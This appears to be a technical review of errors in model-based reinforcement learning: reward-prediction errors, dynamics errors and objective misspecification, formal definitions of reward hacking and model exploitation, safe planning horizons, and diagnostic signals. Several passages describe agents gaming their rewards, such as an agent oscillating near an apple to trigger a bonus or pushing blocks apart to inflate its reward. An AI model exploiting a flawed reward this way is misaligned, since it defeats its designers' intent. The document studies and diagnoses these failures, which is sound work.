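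Even when the labels are correct, a reward model can work for the agent it was trained with and fail for a new one. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents from scratch. They scored every agent by the true reward.

The labels were comparisons between pairs of clips. A program generated them from the true reward using the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard assumption about how people choose:

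$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards of the two clips. A clip whose total reward is 2 points higher is chosen 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

In HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged animal has to run, McKinney and colleagues varied the first agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more training, the first agent earned more true reward, but the new agents earned less. After 8 million steps, most of the clips showed good running, so the reward model probably had too few examples of the transition from bad running to good, where a new agent needs guidance.

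A second experiment shows how the reward model fails where it has few labels. A 20-by-20 grid has two rooms, and the agent earns reward by staying in the inner one. The first agent usually stayed there, so the outer room had few labels. A single network sometimes predicted very high rewards in the outer room, and some new agents went there and earned almost nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks' predictions, every new agent did at least as well as the first one. Networks that train separately seldom make the same large overestimate in the same place, so averaging reduces these errors.

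These are reward-prediction errors, since the labels came from the true reward. They went unnoticed at first because the original agent stayed in states where its reward model was accurate. Both tasks are simple. In another small grid world, training the original agent for longer did not harm the new agents.

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a related failure in a grid world. A reward model closely matched the true reward on an expert's transitions but had learned a different function. In a changed environment, an agent following that model would have gone to an object that destroys the goal and received a true return of 0.

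More recent results are better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used feedback to correct faulty rewards for traffic control, blood glucose and pandemic policy. New agents trained on the corrected rewards were nearly optimal in all three environments. But the glucose agent got worse with much longer training, so a reward that works for one new agent may still fail under more optimisation.

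### Real people and three apples

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent sees a simulated arena from a first-person view and must eat three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the agent can fall off the edge of the arena.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. Labelling took another 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve between −1 and 1 to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions and the next 200 from trajectories with especially high or low predicted rewards.

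The finished ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples per episode on average. An agent without a world model, trained on the true reward, ate all three but fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning, even in the best case. ReQueST's training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all by contractors while they were exploring.

In another version, the distance between two blocks transmits the environment's reward, so an agent can raise its reward by pushing them apart. The ordinary agent did this and hardly learned the task. The contractors' labels did not pass through the blocks, and the contractors were told to give the lowest score whenever the agent came too close to one. Only ReQueST could do the task. Here people supplied information about $R^*$ that the environment's reward lacked, although this works only for tampering that people can recognise.

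The contractors scored the agent by its distance from the nearest visible apple, so even with perfect labels, the best policy was to walk up to an apple and stand there. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a bonus of 100 points whenever the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then fell to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it should when the agent eats an apple. For comparison, standing next to an apple for an entire 100-step plan earns at most 63 points after discounting.

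The agent found another way to get the bonus. It approached an apple, turned sharply away, looked back and repeated the movement. This did not require a reward-prediction error, because contractors were instructed to give 0 when no apple was in view. A perfect reward model would also have produced the drop that triggered the bonus.

The same experiments contained all three kinds of error:

| What went wrong | Error |
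|---|---|
| Apples shimmered in and out of existence in the imagined video | Dynamics error |
| The reward model occasionally ignored an apple in plain view | Reward-prediction error |
| The labels rewarded being near an apple instead of eating it | Objective misspecification |
| The bonus also rewarded turning away from an apple | Objective misspecification |

These errors can also cause one another. Contractors were told to give 0 to video too blurry to understand, and to treat a badly distorted apple as absent. So a plan that leads to a real apple can be labeled 0 if the dynamics model renders the apple badly, and the reward model then learns from that label.

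Rahtz and colleagues found that the reward model's error on held-out labels poorly predicted the agent's performance. The labelled clips were not representative of the states the agent later visited, and contractors found it hard to judge distances consistently.

### The question people answer

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) tried a way to collect imagined behaviour that takes fewer resources. They argue that a program using the game's reward function cannot replace the user, because that function does not correspond to the imagined states. So they ran their comparisons with real users, in a car-racing game.

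Their version of ReQueST took more than three minutes to compute each 50-step clip, or about four hours for its best model. In the alternative method, a person drove in the learned simulator for five minutes, making some mistakes on purpose, and the system cut clips from those drives. With the same type of label, the agent's average score was higher using the human-driven clips, though the evidence for a real difference was weak (p = 0.06).

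The type of label mattered more. Users spent about an hour comparing 500 pairs of clips, and in one version they also said whether each clip was safe. The training target for the preferred clip was 1 if only that clip was safe and 0.75 if both were. These targets trained the reward model to separate safe driving from unsafe driving more strongly than fast from slow. The resulting agent drove on the grass less than agents trained on comparisons alone, but it scored lower than the better of them. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest that plain comparisons suit a real race and the safety question suits a city centre. The same clips can thus produce different given rewards, and the right one depends on what the designers want.

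Asking people to judge success can reward the dynamics model's mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, whose RENEW method relies on judgments of realism, point out that a person judging success may prefer a route that passes through a wall. The reward model then learns to favour an impossible shortcut, which worsens model exploitation even though the person answered sensibly. Judgments of realism avoid this problem but contain no information about which goal people want.

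### When the assumed model of people is wrong

Some methods infer the reward from what people do instead of asking them for scores. The learner then needs a model of how people act on their goals, usually one that assumes people are more likely to choose better actions. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can fit the behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. The agent receives the inferred reward as its objective, so the mistake is objective misspecification.

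Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study how accurate a model of human behaviour must be to infer people's rewards from their actions. Their first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any finite set of observed actions, a person could behave almost exactly as the model predicts and still have their reward inferred incorrectly, with the squared error in its parameters exceeding half its maximum possible value.

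The proof constructs a person with very specific habits. Suppose someone who wants the kitchen cleaned strongly tends to steer the robot at exactly 31.42 degrees. The range of angles is so narrow that the habit hardly changes the person's behaviour overall. But if the data contains that angle, and the learner's model associates it with wanting the hallway cleaned, the learner infers the wrong goal.

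A second theorem excludes such cases by assuming that the probability of each action is *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters $\theta$. Roughly, this means that if raising a parameter has begun to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

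Here $\tilde\theta$ denotes the inferred parameters and $\theta^*$ the true ones. The right side averages the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour $\pi^*$ and the assumed behaviour $\tilde\pi$ over the states the person visits. This average measures the error in the model of people, and halving it halves the bound. The constant $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds. Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation problem that violates the assumption, so the bound does not cover every natural case.

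Hong and colleagues' experiments support the more optimistic theorem. In grid worlds, they simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. A learner that assumes expert play could therefore infer that the crash site was the intended landing place. The error in the inferred location shrank as the learner's assumed model of the players became more accurate.

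However, the unknown reward in Lunar Lander was a single number, the position of the pad. The theory also assumes that perfect knowledge of how people behave would identify one correct reward, which rules out the problem of the two households, where the same data fits different objectives.

### Why noise averages out and bias does not

Labels can be wrong at random or in a consistent direction. Timor and colleagues compare the two for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method that runs K trajectories and makes actions more likely in proportion to the rewards that followed them. Suppose each observed reward is the correct one plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². The noise is as likely to favour a bad action as to count against it, so the average update stays correct. The extra variance in the update is at most

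$$\frac{\sigma^2\,H\,W^2}{K\,(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where H is the length of a trajectory and W measures how sensitive the policy's action probabilities are to its parameters. A hundred times as many trajectories reduces this limit to a hundredth.

Now suppose people consistently add $b(s,a)$ to the correct reward. Let $B$ be the expected discounted sum of these additions under the current policy. The expected squared error of the update is then

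$$\frac{\text{variance of one trajectory's update}}{K} + \lVert\nabla B\rVert^2$$

The second term doesn't contain K. If everyone who sees the robot under the curtain gives it 12 points too many, a million trajectories will only make the push towards the curtain more precise. The term is zero if $B$ is the same for every policy. For example, adding 3 points to every step of a fixed-length task raises every return by the same amount, which does no harm.

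The result for noise holds only if every reward has fresh noise. When an agent trains on imagined trajectories, a reward model supplies the rewards, and between updates it gives the same output for the same input. If the model has fitted a mistaken label for a state, every imagined trajectory through that state repeats the mistake. Generating more trajectories therefore doesn't reduce the error, though collecting more labels can.

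With few labels, even random mistakes can seriously harm training. Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted some of their 500 comparisons to test this. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the agent trained with the safety question remained fairly stable. When they changed answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, it tolerated up to 10% wrong answers but broke down beyond 15%.

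### How to divide a budget

Designers can pay for many rough labels or for fewer careful ones. If scoring one trajectory costs $c$ and leaves noise with variance σ²(c), then under a fixed budget the noise adds the least variance when $c\,\sigma^2(c)$ is lowest. Having three people score each trajectory independently triples the cost and divides the variance by three. The product stays the same, so this is no better or worse than having one person score each of three times as many trajectories. A more careful method is worth its higher price only if it reduces the variance by a larger factor than it raises the cost.

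Another part of the budget goes to learning the dynamics. Timor and colleagues assume that errors shrink as powers of the number of samples, $\varepsilon_{\text{dyn}} \propto N_{\text{dyn}}^{-\alpha}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rew}} \propto N_{\text{rew}}^{-\beta}$, and minimise the bound in Lemma 1. At the best division, an extra dollar reduces the bound equally whether it buys a transition or a reward label. Their rule can be written in terms of spending:

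$$\frac{\text{spending on transitions}}{\text{spending on labels}} = \frac{\alpha}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\text{dynamics term of the bound}}{\text{reward term of the bound}}$$

In a small synthetic environment, they estimated α at 0.11 and β at 0.96. Ten times as much data reduced the squared dynamics error by only 22% but the squared reward error by 89%, probably because a reward is one number and a state consists of many. If the dynamics term is nine times the reward term at the best division of the budget, the designers should spend equal amounts on transitions and labels, since 0.11/0.96 × 9 is about 1. If a label costs as much as ten transitions, they should then buy ten transitions per label.

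The rule is more useful for deciding which way to adjust the ratio of transitions to labels than for setting its exact value. When Timor and colleagues applied it to linear control problems with the worst-case constants from Lemma 1, it typically overestimated the best ratio by a factor of about 2,000. Replacing those constants with measured sensitivities made the rule accurate in tests on other simple problems, but these may be impractical to measure for large systems.

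The reward term in this rule measures how far predictions are from the labels, regardless of what the labels express. In the earlier example, the network predicted 14 for parking when the person's label was 12. If its squared error fell by 89%, the prediction would drop to about 12.7. That is still higher than the 10 for sweeping the hallway, so the robot would still park under the curtain.

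## Can behaviour alone show which error is at work?

Behaviour alone usually can't show which error is at work, because a robot with a wrong model can act exactly like a robot with an accurate model and a wrong reward. Two papers define reward hacking and model exploitation with the same formula, which makes the comparison precise.

### Two definitions with one formula

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions in the same environment. They call the pair *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

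$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi') > J_2(\pi)$$

Here $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two reward functions, so π is better under one and π′ is better under the other. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the same formula to define model exploitation, but there the reward function is fixed, and $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under two *transition models*, which give the probability of each next state. One could be the real environment and the other the agent's learned model.

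Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the robot earns 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. The robot's reward and the owner's are then not a hackable pair, because no combination of rooms earns the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning only the attic earns 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 and is worth 2.

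Whether a reward can safely ignore small differences in value also depends on the numbers. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, giving 1 point for each never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the attic and bedroom together get 2 points and the kitchen alone gets 1, even though the kitchen is worth more (3 against 2.5).

The definitions require only that a reversal exist, not that an agent find it. They are also symmetric, so they include policies with low proxy reward and high true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider these much less worrying, since an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change in the process.

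A wrong reward head fits the formula for hacking because it involves both a given and a predicted reward function. But the fault is in the model, and it does not raise the agent's score on the given reward function. The formulas therefore classify disagreements between scores without identifying which part of the system caused them.

### How a wrong model can look like a wrong reward

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every case of model exploitation can be redescribed as the hacking of some other reward. Suppose a robot acts for ten steps and its rewards are not discounted. It can sweep the hallway for 1 point per step or push at the study door. The door is locked, so pushing earns nothing, but the robot's model predicts that the first push will open the door and that cleaning the study will then earn 15 points. The model correctly predicts only 10 points for sweeping,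 so the robot pushes at the door ten times and earns nothing.

The proof constructs a new reward from each policy's occupancy measure η, its count of actions in each state:

$$R' = \eta_{\text{push}} - \eta_{\text{sweep}}$$

The robot pushes ten times under one policy and sweeps ten times under the other, so $R'$ gives 10 points for each push and −10 for each sweep. Under $R'$, the pushing policy earns 100 in the real house and the sweeping policy earns −100. A robot that knew the door was locked but trained on $R'$ would also push at it. The construction works for any two policies whose ranking the model reverses, because the difference in their returns under $R'$ is the squared distance between their occupancy measures, which is positive.

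No designer would write $R'$, but more plausible rewards have the same effect. Each push might shake dust from the robot's own bin past the sensor, so that the robot really receives 1.5 points. Or the reward head might wrongly predict 1.5 points per push when the robot receives none. With either fault, the imagined return is 15 and the robot pushes at the door, as it does when it expects the door to open. Someone watching from the hallway sees the same ten pushes in all three cases.

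Watching for longer helps only if the robot learns from its failures, because a robot with a frozen model would keep pushing the door whichever fault it had. Unlocking the door is a better experiment, since a robot that expected to get into the study will go in and clean it. But a robot that earns points for both knocking and cleaning will do the same. In general, any deterministic policy is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it takes in each state and 0 for every other action. Designers may have good reason to consider such a reward implausible, but that reason comes from knowing how they built the robot.

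The converse of the theorem fails, so a wrong dynamics model cannot explain every case of reward hacking. Suppose the designers value sweeping at 1 point per step and spinning at 0, wherever the robot is, but the given reward swaps these values, so the robot spins all day. No false prediction about the next state could make a robot with the right reward prefer spinning, because neither activity's reward depends on the state. An observer who knew what the designers wanted, and that the robot planned competently, could therefore rule out a dynamics error, but couldn't tell whether the given reward or the reward head was wrong.

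### Why almost every pair allows a reversal

Reversals are almost unavoidable when an agent can choose from a large set of policies. The theorems require the set to contain an *open subset*, meaning some policy together with all policies that differ from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. They exclude pairs in which one score is the same for every policy or both scores rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that every other pair of reward functions is hackable, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that every other pair of transition models is exploitable.

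The three-room example shows how random choices create reversals. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen was safe when it either cleaned a room or did not. Suppose it can instead clean each room with some probability. A robot that always cleans only the attic earns a reward of 1 and has a true value of 1. One that cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen earns 0.9 but has a true value of 1.9. The second robot earns less reward despite its higher true value, so the pair of reward functions is now hackable.

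The 2026 proof covers rewards and transition models together. At any policy, each score has a direction of small change that raises it fastest. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change raises one score and lowers the other, which is a reversal. If the directions coincide throughout the open subset, the scores must rank all policies in the same order. This last step is the hard one, and it uses the fact that a policy's return is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so a pattern that holds in a small region holds everywhere.

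Considering only policies within a fixed margin of the best one does not help, because any such set still contains an open subset. Considering only nearly deterministic policies does not help either. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. However, both papers assume a finite number of states and actions, which excludes robots with continuous positions. Under the theorems, a reversal of a thousandth of a point also counts as much as one of a thousand points.

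### What changes with a finite set of policies

If designers consider only finitely many policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a finite environment, a safe substitute for the intended reward always exists under mild conditions. Skalse and colleagues prove this by gradually changing a reward function into its opposite. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking. Stopping at the first tie gives a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the original but does not reverse the order of any pair.

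This argument fails if all the policies tie at once. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the original theorem, which did not account for this case. Suppose a robot has three hours and can sweep for one, two or three of them, idling for the rest. More sweeping is always better if sweeping earns more reward per hour than idling, always worse if it earns less, and makes no difference if the two earn the same. Every reward function therefore ranks the three policies in the same order as the original reward function, in the reverse order, or as equal. The corrected theorem excludes policies whose occupancy measures lie on a single line, as these do.

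The theorem guarantees that a safe reward exists, but it doesn't say that the designers have chosen one.

Transition models have no such guarantee. In a version of the 2026 paper's counterexample, a robot starts in a carpeted or a tiled room with equal probability. Vacuuming carpet and mopping tiles earn 1 point per step, and using the wrong tool earns 0. The robot has three policies: always use the right tool, always use the wrong tool, or always vacuum. The right tool earns a point at every step wherever the robot goes, and the wrong tool never earns anything. Always vacuuming falls in between, because the robot might start in either room. Every transition model gives the same ranking, so no safe model gives a different one.

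The counterexample shows only that the theorem about rewards does not carry over to transition models. It does not support the paper's broader conclusion that exploitation persists in finite policy sets, because no model in this task can reverse the ranking, so none can be exploited. Whether some other condition would guarantee a safe model is an open question, but according to the paper, a simple one probably does not exist.

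### How far ahead a flawed model can safely plan

Since tiny reversals do little harm, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines *ε-exploitation*, in which one policy is better than the other by more than a tolerance ε in the real environment but worse by more than ε in the model.

Under this definition, designers can rule out exploitation by limiting how far ahead the agent plans. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in any single step. (The letter δ meant other quantities in earlier formulas.) The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter at a given discount. Exploitation beyond ε is impossible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

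$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma.

With a tolerance of 1 point and a model that misplaces at most 1% of the probability, the safe horizon is 11 steps, which corresponds to a discount of about 0.91. At a tolerance of 1, the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so planning about ten times as far requires a model about a hundred times as accurate. Dreamer's discount of 0.997 gives an effective horizon of 333 steps, for which the model could misplace at most about one part in 110,000 of the probability. Dreamer's 16-step imagined trajectories don't shorten this horizon, because its critic still estimates the rewards beyond them.

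No effective horizon longer than 11 would be safe in general. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step while it runs. With lever A it runs forever, and with lever B it has a 1% chance per step of breaking down permanently. The model has the two levers swapped, so it misplaces 1% of the probability at each step. At an effective horizon of 11, lever A is actually worth 11 points and lever B 10, but the model predicts the reverse. The agent therefore pulls B and loses 1 point, which is exactly the tolerance. At Dreamer's discount, the values are 333 and 77, as in Lobel and Parr's worst case, so the agent loses 256 points from the same 1% error.

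Most errors are less harmful than this. The paper computes the largest reversal in a few three-state examples with a discount of 0.9, considering only policies with the same action probabilities in every state. One model misplaced up to 81% of the probability and allowed a reversal of 0.66 points, compared with the theorem's limit of 8.79. Another misplaced less, up to 64%, but allowed a reversal of 4.35 points, compared with a limit of 8.52. A third misplaced up to 14% and reversed nothing. The size of a model's error is therefore a poor guide to whether the error changes which policy looks best.

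Avoiding ε-exploitation doesn't by itself prevent large losses. Suppose a model predicts returns of 10.5 and 10 for two plans whose real returns are 10 and 100. The agent picks the first plan and loses 90 points, but this isn't exploitation at a tolerance of 1, because the first plan's predicted return is only half a point higher. The safe horizon gives stronger protection than the definition requires. Within it, every policy's return gap is at most ε, so the agent loses at most 2ε compared with the best policy under the given reward. This protection assumes an accurate reward head and doesn't cover misspecification.

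### Can a wrong model give an agent a wrong goal?

Two users of the forum LessWrong, jacob_cannell and TekhneMakre, disagreed about whether errors in an agent's world model can push it towards a wrong goal, as errors in its utility function can. A utility function scores outcomes by how desirable they are. In comments on the post *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, they discussed a hypothetical agent that seeks diamonds in a simulated world and has a learned world model, a planner and a hand-written utility function.

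TekhneMakre objected that the real world can't be simulated perfectly, and that small differences will add up if training pushes an agent hard to maximise something that predicted diamonds well only in a restricted setting. jacob_cannell replied that humans and deep-learning agents manage with imperfect models, and argued that in the real world, errors in the model or the planner need not, and "can't really", bias the agent towards strongly optimising the wrong utility function. TekhneMakre also doubted that an agent trained to pursue predicted diamonds would reliably end up pursuing diamonds.

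The theorems support the weaker part of jacob_cannell's claim. Many model errors don't change the ranking of the relevant policies, and the rest do limited harm within the safe horizon. But it is too strong to say that such errors can't lead to the wrong goal. In the two-lever example, the reward is correct and the planner is perfect, yet the agent consistently pulls the lever that breaks the machine, so an observer might conclude that breaking it was the agent's goal.

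Correcting the model would show which error is at work. An agent with the right reward would switch to lever A, while an agent that valued breakdowns would use the better model to break the machine sooner. A wrong model can produce the same behaviour as a wrong goal in one environment, but only until the agent learns what its actions do. jacob_cannell's claim is therefore more plausible for an agent that keeps learning from the real world than for one that trains inside a frozen model, like Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom player.

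Not every harmful model error makes an agent look as if it is pursuing a different goal. In Talvitie's Shooter game, the malformed explosions gave the agent a reason not to shoot, but no new goal.

The safe horizon also gives some support to TekhneMakre's point that differences add up, since the tolerable model error shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square of the horizon. The theorems don't address TekhneMakre's other doubt, because they compare the scores of policies and don't cover what goals a trained network represents internally.

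A similar dispute concerns learned rewards. In *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Beren Millidge argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) with complex goals would have to learn its utility function from examples, because designers could not write one by hand. The LessWrong version, *AGI will have learnt utility functions*, predicts that if the planner found plans that exploited errors in the learned function, the agent's actions would be incoherent, because they would fit noise in the function rather than "some coherent alien utility". A commenter objected that optimal decisions are coherent for any utility function, so the agent would keep functioning but pursue a bizarre goal.

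As the commenter says, a planner that fully optimises a fixed reward model can behave coherently even when that model is wrong. In McKinney and colleagues' grid world, the agents that went to the overrated room behaved consistently, although they went there because of an error in the reward model. Incoherent behaviour is more likely if the planner searches poorly or the reward head keeps changing. For example, a robot might try the dark rug on Monday, learn that it gives no reward, and try a dark doormat on Tuesday. So a robot may have a wrong reward head even if it drives purposefully to the same useless spot every day, and wandering may be the result of a weak planner with a correct reward head.

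## Which signal can detect which error?

Designers can usually log an agent's predictions and compare them with what happens next, which often shows whether the world model is at fault. Of the six signals in the table, the first five use only the agent's own predictions, observations and rewards. The sixth, an outside judgement of outcomes, is the only one that can detect objective misspecification.

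| Signal | Dynamics error | Reward-prediction error | Objective misspecification | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation or latent loss | Detects it in states the agent visits | Misses it | Misses it | Irrelevant detail, random events, an encoder that discards information |
| Reward loss on fresh real data | Misses it | Detects it in states the agent visits | Misses it | Rare rewards, which hardly affect the average |
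| Ensemble disagreement | Suggests where dynamics models lack data | Suggests where reward heads lack data, if there are several | Misses it | Errors that all the models share, unfamiliar but harmless images |
| Return gap | Detects its effect on the plan the agent ran | Detects its effect on the plan the agent ran | Misses it | Errors that cancel, luck |
| Value error | Detects its effect on long-term estimates | Detects its effect on long-term estimates | Misses it | Faults in the critic itself |
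| Outside judgement of outcomes | Notices only a bad result | Notices only a bad result | Detects it if the judge can see the harm | Mistakes by the judge |

An observation loss compares the predicted image with the real one, while a latent loss compares the predicted code with the encoder's code for the real image. The value error is the critic's estimate for a state minus the discounted sum of the rewards the agent then receives. It has to use real rewards because the imagined ones may be wrong.

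MuZero has no decoder and therefore no observation loss, and the standard version has no latent loss either. In board games it also has no reward loss, so designers can only compare its predicted values with the final result. Neither MuZero nor Dreamer normally includes an ensemble. *Towards Safe World Models* adds that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward but differ in a fact that matters for safety. If the given reward ignores a cat asleep on the rug, MuZero isn't trained to represent the cat, so inspecting its hidden state may not reveal it.

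### What a low loss can hide

An observation loss counts every part of the state, whether or not it affects the agent's decisions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared 55 models of a grid world where the relevant parts were known. Total prediction error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with planning success, compared with −0.84 for error in the relevant parts. Models whose total errors differed by just 1% could have success rates as different as 97% and 37%. The relevant parts depend on the task, and designers often don't know enough to identify them.

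A low reward loss can be equally uninformative when rewards are rare, because a head that always predicts zero is nearly always right. Designers can avoid this by calculating the loss separately for steps with and without a reward.

The data should also come from the current policy. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, trained some Dreamer 3 agents by letting them act and others only on the first group's recorded experience. In a maze, only the agent that had acted reached the goal. Half of the places on its route appeared at least 650 times in the data, compared with about 55 and 37 times for two offline agents. The offline agents' policies led them to places that the data hardly covered, where the world model's loss was high. A loss measured on the recorded data would not have shown this.

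Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in many of their 31 tasks. They also used the loss to decide where an offline agent needed more experience, and one such agent caught up after collecting real data equal to only 6% of its original dataset. However, their loss combines errors in observations, dynamics, rewards and continuation flags, so a rise does not show which prediction failed.

### Models that agree and are wrong

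Unlike a loss, ensemble disagreement is available before the agent acts. It tracks prediction error best close to the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and prediction error in the region that a task policy visits, but only 0.027 in the region that random behaviour reaches.

In *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), disagreement among five predictors failed to detect growing errors during long imagined trajectories in a Dreamer-type model. The trajectories began in unfamiliar states, where the predictors disagreed strongly. Their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted body positions kept growing. The imagined trajectories seemed to drift back to situations that were common in training, where the predictors agreed about what happens,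 although the real body was in a different state. The evidence for the drift comes from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues treat it as an observation that needs further study.

Disagreement can also miss a change in the world. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three models to predict how a block moves when an agent pushes it, then altered the simulation. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.8 times its usual level, but disagreement among the models fell by 23%. A change in lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

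This happened because the models did not use the block's movement in earlier frames, which was the only evidence of a slippery floor. A published model with more training did not use it either. The difference between the prediction and the next observation roughly doubled on the slippery floor, so it was a better warning signal, though it comes one step late. Khan and Šiljak tested only one task, and their three models had received about 5% of the published model's training steps.

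Disagreement can rank errors correctly without matching their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found that disagreement was smaller than the real error in a robot model, both 1 step and 100 steps ahead.

Uncertainty does not measure danger. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot that had to cross an arena with moving obstacles. Penalising plans on which the models disagreed raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%, because the models disagreed most where events were hard to predict, and obstacles were rarely close in those places. A separate predictor trained on past collisions lowered the rate to 14%.

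Wang recommends testing any warning signal against recorded outcomes before using it. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, disagreement scored 0.60 at identifying collisions and the trained predictor scored 0.97. Wang expects disagreement to work better when the agent can observe everything and costs change smoothly.

### A diagnostic procedure

Four comparisons can separate the errors in most cases:

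1. Compare the imagined return with the return received when the same actions run in the environment. If the environment is random, repeat this several times. A clear gap means that the model is wrong somewhere.
2. Run the reward head on the real states from that test and compare its predictions with the rewards received. Any consistent difference is a reward-prediction error.
3. Replace the imagined states with the real ones and recalculate the imagined return. Whatever part of the gap disappears came from wrong states. Replacing a few states at a time shows which ones mattered.
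4. Have the outcome judged by something other than the given reward, even if the first three comparisons found no fault.

The first three comparisons correspond to the terms of one equation. Let $s_t$ be the real state and $z_t$ the imagined state after the same actions:

$$\sum_t\gamma^t\big[\hat R(z_t,a_t)-R(s_t,a_t)\big]=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[\hat R(z_t,a_t)-\hat R(s_t,a_t)\big]+\sum_t\gamma^t\big[\hat R(s_t,a_t)-R(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

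The left side is the return gap. The first sum on the right is the effect of wrong states, and the second is the reward head's error on real states. They can have opposite signs, so a gap near zero is no reason to skip the second and third comparisons. (Adding up absolute differences on the left gives Talvitie's hallucinated reward error.)

The imagined return was 15 in all three of the cleaning robot's failures. When the reward head scores the real states instead of the imagined ones, the return falls to 0 at the locked door, where the dynamics were wrong, but stays at 15 on the dark rug, where the reward head was wrong. Under the curtain, the robot receives the 15 points it predicted, so only someone who checks the floor can find the fault.

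Berger and colleagues made a similar comparison on four control tasks. When the model predicted only one step ahead from states updated with real observations, its reward predictions were accurate. When it ran for up to 50 steps without observations, it predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator, so most of the overestimate came from the imagined states. As Talvitie's Shooter game showed, designers can sometimes correct such an error through either the dynamics model or the reward head, so this finding does not determine which one to repair.

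A return gap measured for one policy may not apply to another. *GroundedDream* (2026) compared success rates in imagination and in a simulator for successive versions of a robot policy. Two world models overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions, which made the differences between versions look smaller than they were.

With MuZero, designers can test the reward output on real states by encoding each real observation and predicting the reward for the next action. They can also restart the model from a newly encoded observation instead of unrolling it further. If this removes the error, it arose during the unroll, but designers can't tell from this test which component caused it.

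### *Events, Not Pixels*: which imagined steps matter

Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, used substitution to find where published world models get the return wrong. They tested three model families (DIAMOND, IRIS and Simulus) on Atari games. Each model generated 60 steps of video from a real starting point, following a recorded sequence of actions. They also replayed the same actions in the game.

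A separate detector, which Liu and Tang trained once per game and then froze, classified every pair of consecutive frames. Its output was the sign of the reward (positive, negative or none) and whether the episode ended. The detector has no memory, so replacing one imagined pair with the real pair changes its output only at that step. Liu and Tang measured the benefit of a replacement as

$$\text{share of error removed}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\,|\hat G_{\text{replaced}}-G|}{\mathbb E\,|\hat G-G|}$$

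where $G$ is the real return, $\hat G$ is the imagined one, and the averages cover 400 starting points. A negative share means that the replacement made the estimate worse.

They replaced the *event transitions*, the steps at which the real game gave a reward or ended, and one step on either side of each. As a control, they replaced the same number of randomly chosen steps. Without this control, the result would be hard to interpret, because random steps often include events in games with frequent rewards.

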